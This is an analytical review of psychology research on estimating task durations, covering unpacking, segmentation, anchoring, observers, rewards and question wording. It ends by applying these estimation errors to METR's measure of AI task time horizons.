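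Naming a part of a task can lengthen an estimate by reminding people of something they had forgotten, such as laying the table, or by giving more weight to something they had in mind only vaguely, such as chopping vegetables for eight. A checklist is useful mainly as a reminder of forgotten parts. In one set of software projects, teams that used a checklist underestimated by 10% on average, compared with 38% for teams that didn't use one. However, an organisation that keeps checklists may also run its projects better in other ways.

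### Which parts are named

Naming parts sometimes reduces an estimate, although support theory implies that it never should. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" to be less likely than death from disease. They suggested that people concentrate on the examples they are given. If so, estimates should stay the same when the examples are ones people would have thought of anyway, and fall when they are unusual and weak, like cirrhosis as a cause of death.

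Hadjichristidis and colleagues tested whether the same is true of time. They asked 152 students at the University of Trento how long they would need to format a dictionary entry. They told one group that the work included adding italics and boldface, told another that it included adding special phonetic characters, and mentioned no particular part to a third. A separate group had confirmed that the phonetic characters seemed slower and harder to add.

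In a second experiment, 101 students imagined that they had just come home from jogging and had a date that evening. The researchers asked how long they would need to get ready, and mentioned either taking off their jogging clothes, which comes at the start, or putting on the clothes they had chosen, which comes at the end. Students asked to list the steps of getting ready rarely mentioned either of these as a separate step. A third experiment, with 125 students, used showering and getting dressed, which come to mind easily. The table gives the average estimates in minutes. For the date, the averages weight men and women equally, although most of the students were women.

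| Task | A quick or late part named | No part named | A slow or early part named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a dictionary entry | 6.2 | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| Getting ready for a date, unusual parts | 48.8 | 57.8 | 74.5 |
| Getting ready for a date, usual parts | 58.1 | 49.3 | 65.2 |

The formatting results show that naming parts of a task can shorten an estimate instead of lengthening it. After the researchers adjusted for the students' computer skills, only the group that heard about italics and boldface differed reliably from the group with no part named, and its estimates were shorter. Everyone could see the finished page, with its phonetic characters, but mentioning the easy work seems to have made the whole job look easy.

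The effect of early and late steps is harder to explain, because undressing and dressing take about equally long. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people imagine the task from the step mentioned, and picture what comes after it in more detail than what comes before. People who start from undressing would then picture the whole preparation, while those who start from putting on their clothes would look back on most of it. In a further experiment with 67 people at the University of Leeds, those who heard about the early step rated how thoroughly they had thought the task through at 7.3 on an 11-point scale, against 5.6 for those who heard about the late step.

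The students in the date experiment also listed the activities they had thought of and estimated how long each would take. Those who had heard about the late step listed about as many activities as those who had heard about the early step, but allowed less time for each, an average of 8.7 minutes compared with 13.6. This fits the explanation, but the students gave these times after estimating the total, so they may have chosen figures that matched it. Some of the answers are also odd, since the men who had heard about the late step planned, on average, to start getting ready at 7.01 in the evening, a minute after the date was due to arrive.

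The figures from the third experiment don't establish Hadjichristidis and colleagues' conclusion that naming usual parts makes no difference. Students who heard about the shower estimated 16 minutes more than those who heard about no part, and mentioning jogging clothes had produced a similar gap of 17 minutes. Neither gap was statistically reliable by itself. The reliable difference in the second experiment was between the early and late steps. In the third, both groups that heard about a usual part gave longer estimates than the group that didn't, as support theory predicts, so a larger experiment might have found an effect.

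Nobody in these experiments formatted the page or went on the date, so it's impossible to say which estimates were most accurate. The experiments do show that a list of a task's parts can mislead. A manager who describes a job to a contractor as "changing a few headings, and so on" may get a shorter estimate than one who describes no parts.

### Adding up separate estimates

Segmentation leaves less room for this kind of influence because each part gets its own estimate. Forsyth and Burt tested segmentation in their office experiments by having one student estimate three tasks as a set and another estimate the same tasks separately. Each set therefore has both kinds of estimate, each from 20 students. Estimates and times are in minutes.

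| Tasks | Estimated | Mean estimate | Mean time taken | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread 3 pages, deliver letters, get river reports | Separately | 24.1 | 15.1 | +60% |
| The same | As a set | 16.1 | 14.5 | +11% |
| Enter 5 bills, buy a candy bar, order 20 applications | Separately | 22.1 | 14.8 | +49% |
| The same | As a set | 17.9 | 12.8 | +40% |
| Proofread 13 pages, write a report, look up contact details | Separately | 77.3 | 77.5 | 0% |
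| The same | As a set | 59.6 | 85.5 | −30% |
| Enter 20 bills, order 100 applications, find journal rates | Separately | 84.7 | 76.6 | +11% |
| The same | As a set | 59.0 | 71.6 | −18% |

(For the second set of short tasks, Forsyth and Burt give 12.1 minutes as the time taken by the students who estimated separately. Their times for the three tasks add up to 14.8, which is the figure used here.)

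The separate estimates added up to more than the estimate for the set in all four comparisons, although the difference for the second set of short tasks could easily be due to chance. Whether separate estimates were more accurate depended on how close the estimate for the whole set was. Students allowed roughly the right time for proofreading three pages, delivering letters and getting river reports when they considered these together, and far too much when they considered them one at a time. They allowed too little time for each set of longer tasks. Only one of the 20 students who estimated the longer proofreading, the report and the contact details as a set overestimated the time. Estimating those tasks separately removed the error almost completely, but for the other set of longer tasks it replaced an underestimate of 18% with an overestimate of 11%.

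The experiments therefore support opposite advice for short and long tasks. Forsyth and Burt report in their abstract that grouping also made estimates for the longer tasks more accurate, but the results in the table and their own discussion show that it made those estimates less accurate.

They had expected the short tasks to benefit from grouping because of rounding. Someone who estimates in multiples of five will allow 15 minutes for three three-minute jobs if she estimates them separately, but ten if she estimates them together, because the total is nine. But rounding to the nearest five can't explain their largest effect on short tasks. The average times for the proofreading, the letters and the river reports each round to five minutes, for a total of 15. The set also took about 15 minutes, so both methods should have given the same answer, but the separate estimates added up to 24.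 The students also rounded their estimates for the sets. The median was exactly 15 minutes for both short sets and exactly 60 for both longer ones.

Forgotten parts can't easily explain the difference either, because the students who estimated a set had read a description of all three tasks in it. Their estimates correspond to the middle term of support theory's formula, where every part is already named, and estimating the parts separately still added between 23% and 50%.

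Delivering letters and proofreading are separate tasks, however, and people might treat the parts of a single task differently. Forsyth and Burt tested this in three further experiments, published in 2008, in which they divided one task into subtasks. Each time, the time people allowed for the subtasks added up to significantly more than the time allowed for the undivided task. In the third experiment, participants marked their answers on a time line instead of writing a number, so they didn't have to choose a round figure. The difference remained, and Forsyth and Burt concluded that rounding probably doesn't cause it.

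*Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (Roy, Burns and Radzevick, 2019) reports that in the 2008 experiments, adding up the parts reduced the error when people would otherwise have underestimated the task, but produced an overestimate when they would have been about right.

People show the same pattern when they forecast their spending, which suggests that it isn't limited to time. In the four studies of *Bigger Not Better* (2014), participants predicted what they would spend over a week, a weekend, a holiday or a particular event, and later reported what they had spent. Listing the details of their expected expenses always raised their predictions. This removed the error when people tended to predict too little, but made them predict too much when they were otherwise unbiased.

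### Why the parts add up to more

If people's estimates grow more slowly than the tasks do, separate estimates will add up to more than the estimate for the whole, even when nobody forgets anything. An invented example shows how this works. Imagine a clerk whose estimates always follow this rule:

estimate = 1.72 × (true minutes)^0.8

The exponent is below 1, so doubling the length of a job raises her estimate by only 74%. She estimates 15-minute jobs correctly, overestimates shorter ones and underestimates longer ones.

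Suppose someone estimates that a 60-minute job will take about 45 minutes. If she divides it into three 20-minute parts, she estimates 19 minutes for each, or 57 in total, so segmentation removes most of her error. But she correctly estimates that a 15-minute job will take 15 minutes. If she divides that job into three five-minute parts, her judgement works in the same way, but she estimates a little over six minutes for each, or about 19 in total, so segmentation introduces an error of about 25%.

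The increase doesn't depend on how long the job is. Dividing a job of T minutes into n equal parts gives:

n × 1.72 × (T ÷ n)^0.8 = n^0.2 × (1.72 × T^0.8)

The bracketed expression on the right is her estimate for the whole job, so dividing the job into n parts multiplies that estimate by n^0.2, which is about 1.25 for three parts. Whether this makes her estimate more accurate depends on how far it was below the actual time.

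More parts don't necessarily give a better estimate. The clerk would get the 60-minute job exactly right by dividing it into four parts, because she judges 15-minute tasks correctly. If she divided it into 12 five-minute parts, she would allow 75 minutes in total. A planner who keeps breaking a project into smaller pieces may therefore end up overestimating it. Nobody knows how small the pieces must be for this to happen in real work, because the task length that people estimate correctly on average varies from study to study.

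The rule is only an illustration, and people don't follow it exactly. It predicts an increase of 25% for three equal parts, while Forsyth and Burt's students added 50%, 23%, 30% and 44%. The students may also have padded each estimate to be safe, which would mean adding padding three times for three separate tasks but only once for a set. If the two extra additions account for the whole difference between the separate estimates and the estimate for the set, each was two to four minutes in the experiment with short tasks and nine to 13 minutes in the one with longer tasks. Any padding must therefore have grown with the work, or with the length of job the students had in mind.

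Dividing a task could raise the total estimate if estimates are pulled towards an expected average. The mechanic whose repairs average 30 minutes, and who gives the details of each repair a weight of 0.7, estimates 51 minutes for a 60-minute repair. If she divides it into three 20-minute stages and judges each as she would a separate repair, she estimates 23 minutes for each and 69 in total. The total is higher because the average enters her calculation three times instead of once. She might not judge stages this way, and if she had a separate idea of how long they usually take, the effect could be much smaller.

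### Errors that carry over from the first part

One argument for estimating the parts of a task separately is that the errors should partly cancel out. If a person is typically wrong by five minutes about each of three parts, and the errors are independent, the total will typically be wrong by 5 × √3, or about nine minutes. If all three errors go in the same direction, none of them cancel out, and the total will be wrong by 15 minutes.

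Roy, Burns and Radzevick found signs that the errors go in the same direction. They studied memories rather than predictions, using recordings and films of known length. In their first study, 381 people recruited online listened to a song and a news report, each just under three minutes long, and filled in a questionnaire in between. The participants didn't know they would be asked about time. Those who heard the news report first overestimated its length, and then gave longer estimates for the questionnaire and the whole session than those who heard the song first.

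The participants estimated the length of the whole session directly after estimating its parts. Their estimates for the parts added up to about 19% more than the parts had actually taken, while their estimate for the whole session was about 15% too short. The whole session even included some time for reading instructions that belonged to none of the parts. Neither method was clearly better, because the errors were similar in size.

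A second study tested the order more directly. Fifty-four students watched three short science films lasting 8 minutes 49 seconds in total. Students who estimated the total before the individual films were about 4% too low on average, and those who estimated the films first were about 16% too high. Considering the parts first lengthened the estimate for the whole, as in the experiments on predictions, but here it made the students less accurate because they would have been nearly right without it.

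Roy and colleagues explain this by anchoring. The parts of a task are shorter than the whole, and people tend to overestimate how long short tasks take. Someone who estimates a part first therefore tends to start too high, and that bias carries over into every later estimate. If so, unpacking a task can raise estimates without making anyone think more deeply about it.

Their third study supports the idea that bias carries over. All 59 students first watched a film that lasted 2.87 minutes. About half later estimated its length, typically overestimating it by about 26%. The researchers told the others the true figure. The students who had made their own estimate then overestimated the total length of all three films by about 22%, while those who had been told the first film's length underestimated it by about 6%. Correct information about one part therefore changed the direction of the error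 in the total. It removed an overestimate of the shortest film but led the students to underestimate the longest one, which the others had judged about correctly.

Anchoring usually means that people stay too close to a number they have just considered, which would have the opposite effect. Forsyth (2006), in *Determiners of accuracy when making an expected duration estimation*, found that people allowed less time for a task if they had just estimated a similar, shorter one, and more if they had just estimated a similar, longer one. By that logic, starting with the smallest part of a job should make the total too low. Consistent with this, students in the toy castle experiments who had just done a half-minute task allowed too little time for the castle. In the film study, however, students who started with the shortest film gave longer estimates for the middle one.

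The difference may be that Forsyth's participants were predicting and Roy's were remembering. It may also matter that a total has to roughly fit its parts. Someone who has just estimated three films at three, three and four minutes is unlikely to say that together they lasted eight. This could explain why the total was higher after the separate estimates, even if the first one had no special influence. In the second study, whether the short or the long film came first made no reliable difference to the total. Giving the total first lowered the later estimates for two of the three films, so the total also affected the estimates of the parts. People seem to keep their answers roughly consistent, even though they don't add them up.

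### When dividing the task doesn't help

Roy and colleagues count Byram's 1997 study of people assembling a computer stand among those in which unpacking had no effect. The figures that Forsyth and Burt take from it don't show a segmentation effect either. The median estimate was 60 minutes for the whole stand, 25 for the table, 15 for the keyboard tray and 15 for the monitor stand. The parts add up to 55 minutes, which is slightly less than the estimate for the whole and further from the 70.5 minutes the work took. This is only a weak counterexample, because medians needn't add up as means do and all four estimates are suspiciously round.

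One possible reason is that the stand had few parts. Wiese and colleagues describe the evidence on unpacking as mixed, and note that the effect is weaker when a task has few components or when its components are easy. People learn little from a list of three items that they could read off the box. This can't be the whole explanation, since three tasks were enough to produce large differences in Forsyth and Burt's experiments. However, those experiments compared separate estimates with combined ones, not estimates made with and without a list.

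The evidence from programming is even less clear. In *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks* (1997), Connolly and Dean had advanced programming students estimate their own working time for entire projects and for their subtasks. Later researchers disagree about what they found. Roy and colleagues count the paper among those in which dividing the task helped, while Wiese and colleagues count it among those in which it didn't. This may be because the results were mixed. Jørgensen's 2004 study of software estimation reports that accuracy improved in only one of Connolly and Dean's two experiments.

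Connolly and Dean also asked for the range of times that the work might take, and dividing the work did not improve these ranges. Almost half of the actual times fell in the top or bottom 1% of what the students had thought possible, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the ranges had been realistic. So students who had thought about every subtask were still far too sure of their estimates. One would expect this if people imagine each part going normally and don't consider that a single bug could take longer than everything else on the list.

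Jørgensen found only one other comparison of the two methods in software development. In it, professionals who built their estimates from parts were more overoptimistic than those who estimated the project as a whole. Roy and colleagues list Jørgensen's own study among those that found no benefit from unpacking. These results count against the view that dividing a task always lengthens the estimate, but two features of large projects could explain them.

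Dividing a task into parts can still produce a low estimate if the list of parts is incomplete. The woman organising her first conference estimated too little time because her list left out some jobs. Someone who bases an estimate on how long the last conference took includes such jobs without naming them. Segmentation leaves them out unless the planner adds time for unlisted work.

The other is that typical durations don't add up to a typical total. Suppose a drive to work most often takes 30 minutes but averages 40. A driver who adds up her most likely times for five mornings gets 150 minutes instead of 200. Each estimate is reasonable for a single day, but the total is 25% too low. Developers make the same mistake when they add up the most likely effort for each of 50 subtasks. To get the total right, they would have to estimate the mean for each subtask, which few say they do. This error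 works against the tendency to overestimate small tasks, and could outweigh it in a project with many uncertain parts.

A detailed list can also become a plan, and people who concentrate on a plan tend to expect it to go well. Carney and Ülkümen (2023), in *Completion Time Estimates Under Epistemic versus Aleatory Uncertainty*, cite a 2003 paper by Buehler and Griffin as evidence that breaking a task into steps can have the opposite effect to the one Kruger and Evans reported. The risk of such optimism seems greatest when people predict a finishing date.

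Carney and Ülkümen propose that the effect of dividing a task depends on what kind of uncertainty people see in it. If people think the result depends on chance, every extra step is another opportunity for something to go wrong, but if they think it depends on knowledge and skill, extra steps may look like better instructions. They tested this in two preregistered studies, although neither directly repeated Kruger and Evans's experiments.

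In the first study, 303 online workers named an upcoming project, estimated how many steps it had and predicted how many days it would take. Among people who saw the outcome as a matter of chance, those who estimated more steps tended to predict longer times. Among people who saw it as knowable, they tended to predict shorter times. Since the participants chose their own projects, the projects may have differed in many other ways. The second study avoided this problem by giving 1,150 people the same recipe, written as either five steps or 15. They first read an article that presented cooking as either a game of chance or a game of skill. The 15-step version raised estimates only among those who had read that cooking was a game of chance. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), which suggests a small effect for a study of this size. Nobody cooked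 the recipe, so the study can't show whether the longer estimates were more realistic.

How far away the task is may matter too. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, reports five studies in which unpacking lengthened estimates less for distant tasks than for tasks coming up soon. Moher suggests that people think about distant events more abstractly, so the steps are less vivid to them even when someone spells them out. This explanation lost much of its support when *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, a report of replications in many laboratories, found that distance in time had almost no effect on how abstractly people think. The standardised difference was 0.08, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Moher's results may still be right, but they would need a different explanation.

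Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, had online workers unpack a to-do list and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. But a to-do list is already a list of parts, and people usually have to fit its items around everything else in their day.

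## Do observers, incentives or the wording of the question reverse the error?

People estimate the same work differently depending on who will do it, what they would gain from an early finish, and how the question is worded. Changing some of these factors produces true overestimates, but mostly when people are estimating how long someone else will take.

### Predicting someone else's finishing date

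In their last study, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 students to predict when another student would finish a computer assignment. Three of these observers judged each of the 41 students who had the assignment. Every observer saw the deadline, which was one or two weeks away, and the student's own prediction. Some observers also read the thoughts the student had written down while predicting, some read the student's memories of when they had finished similar projects, and the rest read both.

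The students expected to finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, so they overestimated the actual time by about as much, in proportional terms, as the students underestimated it. The averages give a log proportional error of about +0.10 for the observers and −0.09 for the students.

However, the observers were no more accurate than the students. Their predictions missed by 2.7 days on average and the students' by 1.8, a difference that chance could explain. Both sets of predictions correlated about equally well with the actual finishing times. The observers had seen the students' predictions, so they may have taken most of their information from those and added a few days.

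The observers seem to have taken more of an outside view. Almost half of them mentioned the student's past in their written thoughts, compared with 2.4% of the students, and the observers were about four times as likely as the students to mention possible problems. But knowing the past can explain only a little of their caution. Observers who had read only the student's thoughts and plans still predicted 8.0 days, while those who had read only about earlier projects predicted 8.8. Perhaps anyone who judges another person's forecast looks for reasons to doubt it.

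The direction of the observers' error was also partly due to chance. These students finished the assignment much earlier than they remembered finishing similar work, so anyone who relied on their record would have predicted too late a date. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to underestimate when people take longer than they did in the past, so anyone who forecasts other people's work, including their research, could make that error.

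### Watching someone count paper

Roy and colleagues found no such difference between observers and the people doing the work. They seated students in pairs across a table and tossed a coin to decide which student would count paper or check spelling while the other watched. Before the work began, both privately predicted how long it would take. The table compares their results, given as medians, with those for the computer assignment, given as means.

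| Task | What people predicted | Own prediction | Observer's prediction | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer assignment | Completion time | 5.5 days | 8.5 days | 6.8 days |
| Counting paper | Performance time | 5.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
| Checking spelling | Performance time | 5.5 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

Observers erred in the same directions as the people they were watching: 70% underestimated how long the paper counting would take, and 70% overestimated the spelling check. The people doing the work did know something the observers didn't, since their predictions correlated at 0.38 with the time they took, while the observers' predictions had almost no correlation with it (−0.06).

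Roy and colleagues cite five earlier studies that compared observers with people doing the task. In the two where observers were less optimistic, people predicted when someone would finish (completion time). In the three that found no difference in bias, they predicted how long the work would take (performance time). Wiese and colleagues' distinction between these two measures makes sense of the results, because only someone predicting a finishing date can allow for another person's delays.

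The two kinds of study also differ in task length, since the finishing-date tasks took days and most of the others took less than an hour. Jørgensen's 2004 study of software estimation is an exception. Roy and colleagues class it as a study of how long work takes, but it involved longer work. It found no difference in bias, though the people who were going to do the work were more accurate. One study can't settle whether task length explains the results, and what the observers knew could also explain them. The observers of the computer assignment knew the student's own forecast and could correct it for optimism, while the observers at the table had only their own impressions.

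Since involvement didn't seem to matter, Roy and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the amount stored in memory explained the error instead. Students gave a short speech on why people should go to college, some with another student listening and some with only the experimenter present. The median speech lasted 35 seconds, and the median estimate afterwards was 60 seconds. Speakers and listeners who remembered more separate ideas overestimated more, but how engaged they said they had felt made no difference.

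This is weaker evidence than the paired predictions. The correlation between people's errors and the ideas they remembered was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in errors. The experiment also tested memories rather than predictions. Listeners reported feeling as engaged as speakers, so the two roles may not have differed in involvement as intended. Rounding to whole minutes could also produce much of the overestimate. The results are fairly good evidence that observers of short tasks make the usual errors, but much weaker evidence that memory is the reason.

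### Rewards for finishing early

Roy and colleagues also cite a 1997 paper on tax returns by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald. People who expected a refund predicted they would finish their returns sooner than people who didn't expect one, but they submitted them no earlier. The prospect of money therefore seems to have made their predictions more optimistic. But people who are owed refunds may differ from other taxpayers in many ways, so an experiment that offers a reward to only some people is a better test.

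The same paper reports an experiment in which students solved word puzzles, some with an incentive to be fast. Forsyth and Burt point out that the control group, which had no such incentive, overestimated on average how long the puzzles would take. The 2005 review by Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie had averaged this group with the others, which hid the overestimate.

MacDonald, who co-wrote the paper, had already run two experiments with a puzzle of this kind. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias* (MacDonald, 1995) describes how students looked for short words in the letters of longer ones, such as "trim" in "histogram". They did two timed rounds and then predicted their time for a third. In the second experiment, some of the 120 students could win $2 for beating their earlier time by a minute, or $4 for beating it by two. The table gives averages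 for the half of the students who were told how long their earlier rounds had taken.

| Reward for speed? | Predicted (minutes) | Taken (minutes) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 7.69 | 7.27 | +6% |
| Yes | 4.95 | 5.48 | −10% |

The error changes direction, but both errors are small enough to be due to chance. Among students who knew their earlier times, the reward reliably shortened the predictions, by 2.7 minutes, and the work itself, by 1.8 minutes, so about two thirds of the extra speed they expected was real. Among students who didn't know their earlier times, the reward had no detectable effect on predicted or actual times.

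MacDonald also offered some students money for an accurate prediction. In the first experiment, this increased the error to an underestimate of almost two minutes, mainly because those students worked more slowly, perhaps feeling less pressure to hurry. The second experiment didn't repeat the result. Among students who knew their earlier times, those offered money predicted about 7.2 minutes and the others 5.4.

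In *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2008) explain why hopes might influence predictions. In their model, people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, but this expectation leads them to spread their work badly over time.

Suppose a man has 20 hours of work to do over two days, and the unpleasantness of a day's work is the square of its hours. If he splits the work evenly, the total is 10² + 10² = 200. If he believes there are only 18 hours of work, he does nine today and finds that he has 11 left for tomorrow, so the total is 9² + 11² = 202, which is only 1% worse. But his optimism also means that today he expects tomorrow's unpleasantness to be 81 instead of 100, which is 19% less.

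The model predicts that a reward for speed makes the man more optimistic, because it gives him something else pleasant to expect, and that a reward for accuracy makes him less so. Brunnermeier and colleagues find that the psychologists' experiments largely bear out both predictions. But the model doesn't explain why anyone would overestimate. If the man believed there were 22 hours of work, he would do 11 today and have nine left for tomorrow, a split as uneven as before, and he would dread tomorrow more. So if the control group's overestimate in the word puzzles was more than chance, it needs another cause, such as caution or the shortness of the task. A reward for speed can remove an overestimate of performance time by shortening the prediction, but it wouldn't create one.

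### Asking how much instead of how long

A manager can ask how long a job will take or how much of it her team can finish this week, and the two answers should agree. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, tested this with 54 professionals at a web-development company, who all read the same list of features for a new system. One group estimated the effort for the whole system, and their median was 220 working hours. The other group first estimated how many features the company could deliver in a week with 30 hours of work, and then how much effort the remaining features would need. Their median total, including the 30 hours, was 85 hours.

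The second group apparently planned too much work for the first week and then assumed a similar pace for the rest. Their answers work out to about 10 hours per feature in the first week and 13 afterwards, while the group that answered the ordinary question allowed about 28. When Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik repeated the experiment with other professionals, the medians were 200 and 120 hours, though chance could explain that difference.

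Nobody built the system for the study, so we don't know how long it would have taken. But 46 outsourcing companies had earlier estimated almost the same system as part of their normal business. Their median estimate was 190 hours, so 85 hours looks far too low. In this form, the inverted question shortens estimates of how long a task will take and probably makes an underestimate worse.

The effect depends on the length of time the question asks about. Students imagined a friend copying 24 pages of a book by hand. Some estimated how many pages she could copy in the first half hour and others how many in the first two hours, and then everyone estimated how long the remaining pages would take. The median estimates were four pages in half an hour and only eight in two hours. The median total for the whole job was 270 minutes among students asked about the first half hour and 420 minutes among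 those asked about the first two hours.

Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen, in *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*, found that inverting the question reverses the usual effect of task size. People asked how long a task will take expect to work faster on large tasks than on small ones, but people asked how much they can do in a given time expect to work more slowly in long periods than in short ones. Halkjelsvik and colleagues suggest that people underestimate large amounts relative to small ones, whether of time or work. This would make them optimistic about long jobs when they answer in minutes, and pessimistic about long periods when they answer in pages.

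The example of the friend's copying shows how the error could reverse. If she copies six pages an hour, the forecast of four pages in half an hour is one page too many, but the forecast of eight pages in two hours is four too few. Expecting too little work in a given time is the counterpart of allowing too much time for a given job. The friend is imaginary, so her real speed is unknown, and at three pages an hour both forecasts would be too optimistic. Fradera (2011), in *Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed*, notes that teams ask how much work they can finish in a given time whenever they run a project in short increments, as many in information technology do.

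### Mentioning a generous time limit

Goswami and Urminsky (2020), in *More time, more work*, compared estimates with real working times. They had 116 people solve the same jigsaw puzzle on a computer, with a limit of five minutes, 15 minutes or no limit. Everyone finished in time, and the limits made no reliable difference to how long they took. Other people then estimated the solvers' average time, knowing that the limits had been assigned at random. They could earn up to a dollar for accuracy.

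| Time limit | Average time taken (minutes) | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.24 | 3.49 | +56% |
| 15 minutes | 2.75 | 6.89 | +151% |

Both groups overestimated performance time, but they were estimating other people's time, not their own. The limit caused the difference between the groups but perhaps not the whole error, because people often overestimate two-minute tasks anyway.

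Judges may give longer estimates when the time limit is longer because they expect workers to slow down when they have more time. Most judges did believe that workers generally do this, but the limit influenced them no more than it influenced the other judges. Goswami and Urminsky tested the idea further with an imaginary worker who didn't know there was a limit. The judges read that everyone in an earlier group had solved the same puzzle in under 28 minutes. Their estimates averaged 26.4 minutes when the limit was 30 minutes and 29.8 when it was 45. Strictly, this shows only that the longer limit led to longer estimates, since there was no real worker to time, but an average of 29.8 minutes is hard to defend when everyone in the earlier group took less than 28.

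Goswami and Urminsky propose that people have learned to associate long time limits with big jobs, so a long limit makes a job seem bigger. In another experiment, judges thought a puzzle with a 50-minute limit probably had more pieces than one with a 35-minute limit, even though they knew a coin toss had decided which puzzle got which limit. The effect disappeared when judges saw the full range of times people had taken without a limit, which amounts to giving them an outside view.

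Goswami and Urminsky also tested for anchoring by asking some judges whether a worker with no time limit would need more or less than five minutes, and then asking for an estimate. These estimates averaged 9.1 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes when the worker had a five-minute limit, and they conclude that a limit works differently from an anchor. But only 35% of the judges given the anchor estimated more than five minutes, so a few very large guesses must have raised the average, and comparing medians would be more convincing.

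The observers of the computer assignment may have reacted to deadlines in a similar way. With a week to go, they predicted 5.1 days, while the students themselves predicted 3.6. With two weeks, they predicted 11.7 days and the students predicted 7.4. This is partly sensible, because students do finish later when their deadlines are later. A time limit might also lengthen people's estimates for their own work, as Roy and Christenfeld suspected it did for the students who folded rabbits. Goswami and Urminsky's experiments don't test that, because participants estimated only how long other people would take.

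### Thinking about how or why

Even without a limit or a reward, an estimate can depend on what a person has just been thinking about. According to construal-level theory, which concerns how abstractly people think, someone who considers how to do a task will expect it to take less time than someone who considers why to do it. Siddiqui, May and Monga (2014) argue in *Reversals of task duration estimates* that this is true only of simple tasks, and that thinking about how to do a complex task makes the estimate longer.

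For example, a man waiting for his wife to dress for a party might estimate 15 minutes if he thinks about how she will do it and 20 if he thinks about why. For a colleague's report, he might estimate six hours after thinking about how she will write it and four after thinking about why. (These figures are invented.) Thinking about how plausibly brings the steps to mind, so a job with a few easy steps looks quick and one with many difficult steps looks slow. Hadjichristidis and colleagues saw something similar when they mentioned italics or phonetic characters to people estimating how long a formatting job would take.

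The examples in *Reversals of task duration estimates* are a colleague's report and a spouse getting dressed, so the finding is mainly about how long other people take. It also only compares two groups of estimates with each other, so the longer estimates aren't necessarily overestimates. If people tend to allow too much time for simple tasks and too little for complex ones, thinking about how a task is done would make both estimates more accurate. Testing this would require measuring how long the report and getting dressed actually take.

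## Do estimates of task length in AI research show the same errors?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ranks them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the working time a skilled person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) call this measure the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

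To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has each model attempt each task about eight times, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model's chance of success is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds, and its much later model o3 had one of about 110 minutes. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days.

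If METR's durations were all double the true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving the horizon would delay the date when models can do a month's work by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. So a proportional error that changes with task length matters more than a constant one. If METR's durations followed the invented clerk's rule, in which estimates grow as the true time to the power of 0.8, a true doubling time of 7 months would be measured as 8.75 months.

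### Which durations METR measured

In the 2025 study, METR timed people on 148 of 169 tasks, and researchers estimated how long the other 21 would take. Some of those estimates drew on test runs that didn't meet the conditions for a proper timing. The study counted seven research tasks as eight hours long because participants had eight hours to do as well as they could.

The measured times are also biased. METR counts only successful attempts, and on many of the longer tasks fewer than half the attempts succeeded. People who gave up might have needed much longer to finish, so Kwa and colleagues expect the measured times for long tasks to be too short. The thesis study had the same problem because it left out the four students who never handed in a thesis.

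Short tasks, by contrast, can seem longer than they are. In recordings of people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that between a quarter and three quarters of the time went on reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that its durations probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it times know less about the task than someone who does such work every day. METR's scale may therefore overstate the length of short tasks and understate the length of long ones, even when the times are measured rather than estimated.

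Estimates, rather than measured times, have since come to make up a larger share of the times for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, but had measured human times for only five of these. If the estimators underestimated long tasks, as people often do, the strongest models can do longer tasks than their horizons indicate. But the estimators weren't predicting their own work, and some could consult test runs, so they may not have made the usual error.

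### Estimates compared with measured times

Kwa and colleagues did compare some estimates with measured times. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that annotators had sorted into four bands by how long a fix should take. They represented each band by the geometric mean of its limits, which was 3.9 minutes for the band below 15 minutes and 120 minutes for the band from one to four hours. They then timed people doing six of the tasks.

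The four tasks from the shortest band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9. The two from the longer band averaged 131.6 minutes. The log proportional error was therefore about −0.93 for the short tasks and −0.04 for the long ones. Unlike people in laboratory studies, the annotators badly underestimated the short tasks and were nearly right about the long ones.

Part of the short-task error comes from the conversion, since the annotators never said "3.9 minutes". Even so, three of the four tasks took longer than the band's 15-minute limit. More importantly, the annotators were estimating for an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code, while the people METR timed were new to it. If a newcomer needs half an hour to get to know the code, a four-minute fix takes her 34 minutes and a two-hour fix takes her 150. The first estimate then looks far too low and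 the second looks fairly good, although both were right for the engineer the annotators imagined.

Kwa and colleagues also compared METR's own programmers with outside contractors on four problems in METR's code. The programmers took 5, 5, 5 and 20 minutes, and the contractors took 69, 81, 93 and 113. The contractors took between about 6 and 19 times as long, but the difference was between 64 and 93 minutes each time. This is roughly what we would see if unfamiliarity with the code added a fixed amount of time to each problem, though four problems are too few to establish that.

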